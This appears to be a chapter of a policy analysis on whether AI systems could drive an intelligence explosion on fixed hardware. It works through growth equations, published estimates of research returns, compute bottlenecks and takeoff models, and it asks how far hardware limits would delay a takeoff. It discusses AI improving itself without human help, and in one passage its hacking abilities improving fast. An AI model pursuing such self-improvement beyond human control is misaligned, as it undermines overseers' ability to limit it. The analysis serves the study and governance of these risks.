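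## Self-improvement on a fixed amount of hardware

People did nearly all of the research behind the efficiency gains measured so far. If AI systems take over that research, each gain would also let the same chips run more AI researchers. A takeoff might then need no new hardware.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called for a theory of the returns on cognitive investment. It would describe how much smarter a system gets by working on its own intelligence, and whether reinvesting that improvement produces larger or smaller gains.

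Good's conclusion doesn't follow without such a theory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet". Even such an AI's progress could slow if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

### The growth equation

Recent models of self-improvement start from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it like this:

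dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

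The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.3, the team's yearly percentage improvement has halved by the time efficiency has risen tenfold.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power that runs it, C, multiplied by its efficiency:

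L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's law gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

If p is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate falls over time if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is a different number from the returns to research, r = λ/β.

To see where λ/β comes from, suppose that research labour doubles. Efficiency then grows 2^λ times as fast. As efficiency improves, ideas get harder to find, and the growth rate returns to its old level once efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings.

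When the researchers are AIs, those doublings of efficiency also add labour. If r is above 1, they add more labour than the original doubling did, and progress accelerates. The condition r > 1 is the same as p > 1, since both require λ > β.

As an example, take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, so that p is 1.2 and r is about 1.67. Let efficiency start at 1, and let the growth coefficient, δ × C^λ, be 1 per year. The solution is:

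A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2t)^5

The denominator reaches zero after five years, and the curve turns vertical. With a tenth of the compute, the coefficient falls to 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32, and the curve turns vertical after about 16 years. The table compares these two cases with slower kinds of growth.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.2 with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
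| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Vertical | 6.7 |
| 10 | 243 | 22,000 | | 149 |
| 15 | 1,024 | 3.3 million | | 2.8 million |

The first three columns of results are hard to tell apart after one year. Nobody has to believe that efficiency really becomes infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. He treats the vertical line as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

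### What a hardware limit changes

Neither p nor r depends on C, so in this model the amount of hardware determines how fast an explosion happens, but not whether it happens. If r is above 1, any amount of hardware eventually leads to an explosion, so no amount is permanently safe. If r is below 1, even the largest data centre only produces a burst of progress that slows down.

This makes time the most important input to Cogliati's function AGIT. If r is above 1, AGIT would be true for any machine that can run an AI researcher, given enough years.

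A hardware limit can still delay the explosion by a long time. Dividing the compute by n multiplies the time to the explosion by n^λ. In the example, a thousandfold cut extends the time from five years to about 158. Dividing the compute by Cogliati's margin of 2.4 trillion would extend it to more than 7 million years, which is safe enough for any practical purpose.

The delay depends heavily on λ. With p still at 1.2, a thousandfold cut would delay the explosion to about year 40 if λ were 0.3, and to year 5,000 if λ were 1. When λ is low, many of the AI researchers a limit removes would mostly have duplicated each other's work, so removing them makes less difference.

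These figures are too optimistic in one way, because human researchers would keep improving algorithms while the AI worked slowly. Under a very strict hardware limit, humans would do most of this research, and the limit would give little protection unless a government also slowed human research, as MIRI proposes.

In other ways the model may underestimate how much hardware limits slow self-improvement. It leaves out the ceiling on software efficiency and researchers' need for chips to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether that need could slow progress. The model also omits the evidence that some algorithms, such as transformers, help more in larger training runs.

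A hardware limit also removes other ways for AI to speed up its own progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes feedback through software, through better chip designs, and through robots that build more chip factories. It gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate after full automation, about 75% with chip design included, and about 90% with all three loops. These rough judgements ignore obstacles such as regulation, but they suggest that freezing hardware would reduce the risk but leave a large part of it.

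### The evidence on r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Researchers can estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers grows 2.4-fold, the logarithmic growth rates are 1.10 and 0.88, so r is about 1.25.

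*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the published estimates. Eth and Davidson get a range of 1 to 4 by comparing efficiency doubling times in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, which has some of the better data, and adjust for other kinds of progress. Ege Erdil and colleagues use computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make separate estimates for language models and computer vision.

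| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

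Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Computing power for experiments has grown faster than the number of research staff, so counting it as an input makes the denominator larger and r smaller.

The history is also limited to human researchers. It can show how quickly ideas became harder to find, but an AI workforce might duplicate more or less of its work than people do. Copies of one model might all try the same thing, or they might coordinate much better than competing companies do.

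When r is close to 1, even a good measurement might not settle whether doublings of efficiency will speed up or slow down. If λ is 0.5 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before. If r is 0.83 instead, each takes about 7% more. The two cases could easily look the same for the first doubling or two. After ten doublings, though, the next one takes about half as long as the first if r is 1.2, and about twice as long if r is 0.83.

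### How long each round of improvement takes

The vertical line in the example depends on the assumption that every gain in efficiency starts contributing to research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to design an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the gain is available. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, although fine-tuning and similar improvements take less time.

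Ord calls the time for one round of feedback the generation time. He shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum above zero, efficiency cannot become infinite in a finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into that time and each adds a finite amount, however large.

If we apply the equation from the example once every three months instead of continuously, efficiency reaches about 200 after four years, compared with 3,125 in the original. It reaches about 2,400 after five years, when the original curve turns vertical, and about 100,000 after six. Growth is still faster than exponential, so the lack of a vertical line would give a government little reassurance.

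To get a vertical line, the rounds must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on take 2 years in total, but the total for rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on grows without limit. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

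When the Zeno condition holds, adding the same small improvement in every round is enough, because there are infinitely many rounds. Even enormous improvements are not enough if the condition fails.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, so speed becomes infinite after four years. A hardware limit would rule out this process, since the researchers could never move to faster machines. The software version needs AI that keeps reducing the time it takes to train and test its successor.

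Ord also shows that even without delays, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. This happens if dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), for instance because each researcher gets slightly more productive as the total number grows. Efficiency then grows as an exponential of an exponential. Only a narrow range of equations produces this kind of growth without delays, but with a minimum generation time it is the normal result of accelerating feedback.

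He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can make the generation time arbitrarily short. Some rounds take seconds, such as when an agent rewrites the program that manages its tools, but he expects the gains from such rounds to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over the research, then continue as a much faster exponential once the rounds could not get shorter, and finally level off.

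This is only partly reassuring because, as Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the problems that moderately powerful ones cause.

A hardware limit should lengthen the generation time at first. A training run that takes three months would take 30 months on a tenth of the chips, unless the developer makes the model smaller or the algorithm more efficient. Efficiency gains would gradually shorten the generation time again, so the limit would delay the fast rounds without setting a permanent minimum on their length.

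Governments could ask for generation times before they have a good theory, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report them, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. But he warns that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because weak returns at one stage can be followed by strong ones later.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a threshold like the k of a nuclear system and concludes that the delay in the feedback determines how soon anyone can see that an AI has crossed it. Watching the speed of progress is a poor substitute for measuring the feedback itself, because rapid progress can have other causes, such as more chips, and a system that has crossed the threshold may at first improve slowly.

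### Why both capability and efficiency have to improve

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects to treating research labour (L) as a single quantity. If L were just the number of copies multiplied by their efficiency, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

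Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on its share per unit of compute.

Efficiency alone would not sustain an explosion because, as in Davidson's takeoff model, the remaining human work limits total output. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, that limit is the output of the human staff multiplied by:

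1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when half of the tasks are automated, compared with Davidson's eightfold, and about 370-fold when 90% are automated.

Greater capability alone would not be enough either. AI could do more of the tasks, but the same chips would have to cover all of them. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers would stay the same while ideas became harder to find.

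An explosion on fixed hardware therefore needs two separate returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The amount of compute appears in neither formula, so here too a smaller computer would delay an explosion without preventing it.

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four published rates of progress and gets 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, because this determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. The research staff of leading companies grows at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives estimated returns of 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

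Capability is harder to measure, since no one has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He then uses the time skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks to work out how the total hours are spread between short and long tasks. From the pattern among tasks longer than four hours, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

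AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, the only part that would continue on fixed hardware. The capability returns come to 3.45, so the share of work that only humans can do is shrinking more than three times as fast as an intelligence explosion requires.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, he drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

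| Condition | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations that produce an explosion when the inputs cover the range of the available evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

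He also calculated how much learning each input exactly would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. The rest depends on how the efficiency rate combines with the other inputs. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

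Existing measurements disagree enough to change the answer. The 1.57-fold yearly gain from Patel and Han's small experiments would give efficiency returns of about 0.5, while the sixfold gain from the study that combined 38 tests would give about 2.1. Both rates are for training models rather than running them, so they are only a rough guide.

If efficiency is the weaker side, it is the better target for a government that wants to prevent an explosion. Efficiency returns would have to fall by about 6% to reach 1 at the main estimate, and by 60% at the top of the interval. This supports MIRI's case for restricting algorithm research as well as hardware, although a government would not know how large a reduction it needed.

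The capability estimate depends on a long extrapolation. None of the 96 tasks took people longer than 18.5 hours, while research projects can take months, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most real research. In the model, humans always do some tasks, so it does not describe what happens when AI can do everything. If an AI became better than any person at choosing what to investigate, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency.

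### How strong the feedback is now

Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether existing AI already improves itself strongly enough. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates without further outside help if the product is above 1:

returns to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

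They set the first number at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Models gain about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The product is then above 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

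The best evidence they found suggests a productivity gain of about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

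Feedback can still speed up progress when the product is below 1. The product works much like k in the formula for subcritical multiplication, 1 ÷ (1 − k). At 9% per point, the product is about 0.59 and the formula gives about 2.4. In this model, the algorithms of a company that kept hiring researchers would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without the feedback. At 13% per point, the factor would be 6.5.

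However, the 9% estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that these models had become much more useful to its researchers.

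In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as a shortage of data, but find none of the evidence overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be real but limited to some kinds of work. AI is best at work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage free, the run would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI learns to improve the other stage too.

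Similarly, AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. The safety margin of a hardware limit depends partly on whether the abilities that improve rapidly include the ones Cogliati worried about, such as manipulating people or breaking into other computers. Breaking into computers seems more likely to improve rapidly early on, because a program can often check whether a break-in has worked.

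Companies could greatly reduce this uncertainty by publishing records they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research.

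## Whether a shortage of research compute would stop a takeoff

The growth equation for self-improvement includes only research labour, but AI research also needs experiments. Nobody can reliably predict from theory whether a new idea will make a model better, so researchers train one model with the change and one without, which takes chips. If algorithms became a thousand times more efficient, a company could run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, but they would all have to share the same chips for experiments. If they spent most of their time waiting for results, a hardware limit would slow a takeoff far more than the growth equation implies.

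### Research effort with a fixed supply of compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant. For AI research, the inputs are experimental compute, K, and research labour, L:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

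Suppose γ is 0.5 and compute, labour and research effort all start at 1. The table shows how research effort changes when only labour grows.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort 266-fold when σ is 2, but only doubles it when σ is 0.5, after which adding more AI researchers achieves almost nothing. Whenever σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling proportional to the amount of experimental compute. A government that cut experimental compute to a tenth would therefore cut the maximum research effort to a tenth, however many AI researchers a company ran.

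A ceiling on research effort slows progress but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example of self-improvement, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 3.7 years. If research effort can never more than double, the same gain takes at least 16 years, and growth keeps slowing because ideas get harder to find. With a tenth of the research compute, these times become about 12 and 52 years.

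Whitfill and Wu worked out when an intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With equal weights that threshold is 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates so far. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

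### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest combination of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. Under this assumption, σ determines how much a company increases its compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price falls tenfold, compute per researcher rises 100-fold when σ is 2, about threefold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is zero.

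With this method, they estimated σ at 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for scarce compute. But they suspected that a laboratory needs larger experiments as its models grow, so they tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and estimated σ at −0.10. The theory rules out a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

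The two versions give opposite answers because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the period, compute made up a rising share of the companies' research costs and wages a falling share. The price of an arithmetic operation fell steeply relative to wages. If research depends on the number of operations, the companies bought vastly more compute as it became cheaper, which suggests that compute and labour can replace each other. But training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If research depends on those experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them even as they became more expensive, presumably because more staff could not replace them.

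The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, took many wages from job adverts and salary websites, and could not separate researchers from other staff. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, although the result depends on how that number responded to prices.

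Even the figure of a third is doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that other research used about nine times as much as those runs. The two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not affect σ if it stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

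The first version has better data, but its estimate of σ should stay about the same when the calculation also includes the size of training runs, and it does not. The estimate also depends on how the researchers price compute. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar even though the first value is above 1 and the second is below it. The difference between 0.89 and 1 is within the margin of error. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still let research effort rise around 300-fold before reaching its ceiling, so it matters how far below 1 the true value is.

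Companies could help settle the question by disclosing how much compute they use for experiments each year and how large those experiments are. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A company could, for example, randomly assign teams either more compute or more AI assistance, then compare how much each group improves a model. Researchers would also need to know whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, which Epoch AI calls a key crux.

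### Ways to get by with less compute

Epoch AI has argued that experiments and ideas are probably complements in AI research, as labour and capital often are elsewhere. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.7. If the same value held for AI research and both inputs had equal weight, AI progress could reach at most about five times its current speed. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson says he was told that economists' estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times the current one.

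He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

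The economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They could also improve models without large experiments, for example by building better tools around an existing model.

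More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves, a company can run twice as many experiments at that ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are useful. Better algorithms make those experiments more informative, but don't increase the number a company can run on its chips.

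Forethought answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The lack of a visible slowdown is decent evidence that they weren't, but research staff and budgets also grew enormously over those years, which may have hidden one. Gundlach's team also found that most of the gains they could explain came from methods that work much better in large training runs.

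A hardware limit would stop the largest training runs from growing, so a company could keep running the same number of experiments near the maximum size. Testing whether an idea works at that size would be easier than it is now, when the maximum keeps rising. The limit would still prevent anyone from discovering methods whose advantage appears only in much larger runs.

In Davidson's extreme example of labour replacing compute, infinitely many AGIs do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads. That can't help when hardware is capped, because the AGIs run on chips too and would use them far less efficiently than an ordinary program.

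His most important reason for a higher σ is that a company needs only one way around the shortage. In the formula for research effort, scarce compute holds back the whole effort, but AI researchers could move to whichever kind of research needs the least compute. However, an approach that needs few experiments may also run out of improvements sooner.

Davidson thinks a maximum speed below ten times the current one is implausible, and expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1. He argues that in that range the shortage would make little difference early in an explosion. But a thousand times more labour raises research effort 10-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 32-fold at a σ of 1, a threefold difference. With a million times more labour, the difference is about 40-fold. Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.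 He based this estimate largely on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and described his post as a rough research note.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, includes experimental compute in the December 2025 version of its takeoff model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The group's previous model counted only labour. Adding experimental compute made the predicted date for AI that is better than the best human programmers about a year later.

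The model divides the takeoff into three stages. AI first automates all of a company's coding, then learns to choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human help until it becomes an ASI. The forecasters call skill at choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste". In simplified form:

research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

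Experiment throughput combines coding labour with experimental compute, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87. Even unlimited coding labour would raise research effort only about 15-fold at the median settings. A shortage of compute does not limit the gains from better research taste in the same way. Taste multiplies the progress made from experiments, so an AI that chooses them twice as well gets twice as much progress from the same chips.

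Whether a takeoff accelerates on fixed hardware therefore depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. To test this, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, considered a case in which AI has fully automated research and only its taste improves. At his median settings, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In other simulations, the explosion loses momentum and the company needs more compute to reach ASI. A hardware limit could prevent the company from getting that compute.

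Lifland's simulations give a 26% chance that AI gets from automated coding to ASI in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in less than three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because companies could switch to research that needs less compute, and partly because AI might speed up chip design and production. A strict hardware limit would largely rule out that speedup.

The effect of a limit also depends on when it starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, prefers settings under which AI automates coding in 2030 and becomes an ASI 1.3 years later. If compute for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, automated coding arrives in 2039, and ASI more than five years after that. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, automated coding arrives in early 2031, and ASI about four years later. An early freeze has a much larger effect because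 companies keep the chips they already have, and they have fewer of them early on.

In a modified version of the model, median progress is about six times slower for companies with a tenth of their current compute than for companies whose compute is frozen at its current level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The simpler growth equation gives a slowdown of only 3.2 times if λ is 0.5. The larger slowdown makes sense because a tenfold cut leaves less compute both for finding better algorithms and for training models with them.

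These results depend partly on judgement. The forecasters say that evidence supports only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They estimated the value of extra experimental compute by polling AI researchers. The 90% interval for the effect of unlimited coding labour is 2-fold to about 200-fold. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding will be automated.

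### A threshold that leaves out the amount of compute

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev describes self-improvement with a number much like the nuclear factor k:

R = χ × a ÷ h

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next model, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. (The paper's symbol for h is σ, which here does not mean the elasticity of substitution.) A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effect dies out if R is below 1.

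Suppose a small improvement would raise research productivity by 3%, while ideas get 2% harder to find. If only half of the productivity gain survives, R is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. If 80% survives, R is 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2.

The amount of compute does not appear in the formula. Extra chips speed up research, but researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, so the balance stays the same. However, a shortage of experimental compute could reduce χ, since an idea that nobody can test is unlikely to reach the next model. A strict enough hardware limit might then push R below 1. The paper allows for this possibility, but its hardware scenarios do not include it.

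A hardware limit on each company might not stop a takeoff even if it did reduce R. When companies learn from each other, an improvement at one can speed up research at another, whose improvements can then speed up research at the first. If two identical companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined figure is 1.1, so progress accelerates across the industry even though neither company could sustain it alone.

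The hardware scenarios cover only whether there are enough chips to run the AI that the software makes possible. They use the ratio of available compute to the compute an AGI requires, at the time when the software is good enough for an AGI. The paper assumes that an ASI requires 100 times as much compute as an AGI, and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. The years and shortfalls in the table are calculated from these assumptions. They also assume that a shortage delays the use of better AI but does not slow the research behind it.

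| Available compute ÷ compute required for AGI | With growing hardware | Shortfall for ASI if hardware is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No delay | 12.5-fold |
| 2 | AGI on time, ASI about 4 years late | 50-fold |
| 0.75 | AGI about 1 year late, ASI about 8 years late | 133-fold |

If hardware were frozen, even a ratio of 8 at the arrival of AGI would leave too few chips for an ASI. But if better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 3 each year, they would make up a 50-fold shortfall in less than four years.

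Almost all the numbers in these scenarios are illustrative. The paper assumes the hundredfold requirement, the growth of hardware, the levels of ability that count as AGI and ASI, the strength of the feedback, and how quickly progress gets harder. Only the baseline date for AGI, 2050 without self-improvement, is loosely tied to surveys of experts. The paper treats a half-year delay between an improvement and its effect on research as plausible, but does not measure it. Changing only the parameter a from 0.5 to 15 shortens the time from AGI to ASI from 53 years to less than six months. The scenarios therefore show which quantities matter, but not which ratio of compute a government should aim for.

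### How far software could go

Even if scarce compute doesn't stop a software explosion, there is a limit to how efficient software can become. Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (range 9 to 15) before reaching physical limits.

The estimate starts from the same figure as Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^24 FLOP for the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Forethought assumes that a future model would need about 10^29 FLOP of training for each of its operations to be as useful as one of the brain's, which would make the brain five orders of magnitude more efficient at learning. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for possible gains beyond the brain, because a program could have much better lessons than a person gets, spend all its time learning, and use algorithms without the brain's biological constraints.

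Both steps are rough estimates. If a model reached that level with 10^27 FLOP of training, the first step would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. The second step spans a factor of a million and depends on judgements about how wasteful human learning is.

For comparison, better chip technology might add about 6 orders of magnitude, around 2 of them with the current type of chip. Building more chips might add another 5 with the energy available on Earth. A hardware limit would rule out these 11 but leave the 12 from software. If software kept improving threefold a year, those 12 would take about 25 years to use up, so the physical limit alone gives little reason to expect a takeoff to stop early.

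An explosion would probably slow down well before that. Davidson and Houlden hold experimental compute constant and estimate how much progress AI could make before the feedback weakens. They give about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their "years of progress" include the gains that usually come from more compute as well as those from better software.

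Twelve orders of magnitude are hard to translate into a level of ability. If the relationship Whitfill and colleagues found between compute and task length held up to the limit, a model that could do one-hour tasks would progress to tasks that take a person about 140 years of full-time work. This is a very long extrapolation, but even a small part of such a gain would take AI far beyond its current abilities without any new chips.

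Forethought's figures also suggest that a fixed training limit could eventually become too high. MIRI's proposed ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, the same amount of computation as a human childhood. With software as efficient as the brain, a developer could train a human-level AI at that limit. If software became another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient, the same training would take only 10^20 to 10^14 FLOP.

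At the higher figure, one H100 would need a little over a day, and a Cray-1 about 20,000 years. At the lower figure, the Cray-1 would need about a week, if everything the AI had to learn fit in the machine's 8 MiB of memory.

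## Calculating how far better theory would narrow the margin

Estimates of the computing power a dangerous AI would need range from an old home computer to more than anyone has. A government that wants a hardware limit still has to pick a number. It could describe its uncertainty with a probability distribution, decide how much risk to accept, and calculate the limit from the two. It could use the same calculation to judge the value of a piece of research, by finding the new limit that the research would allow.

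Nobody has measured the standard deviations and probabilities in this calculation, so all of them are illustrations.

### From a bell curve to a limit

Suppose the dangerous threshold, measured in orders of magnitude, follows a bell curve centered on the best estimate, with standard deviation s. If s is 1, there is about a 68% chance that the threshold is within a factor of 10 of the best estimate. If s is 4, there is the same chance that it is within a factor of 10,000.

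Suppose also that the government accepts a 0.1% chance that the threshold is below its limit. Only 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the middle, so:

margin = 3.09 × s

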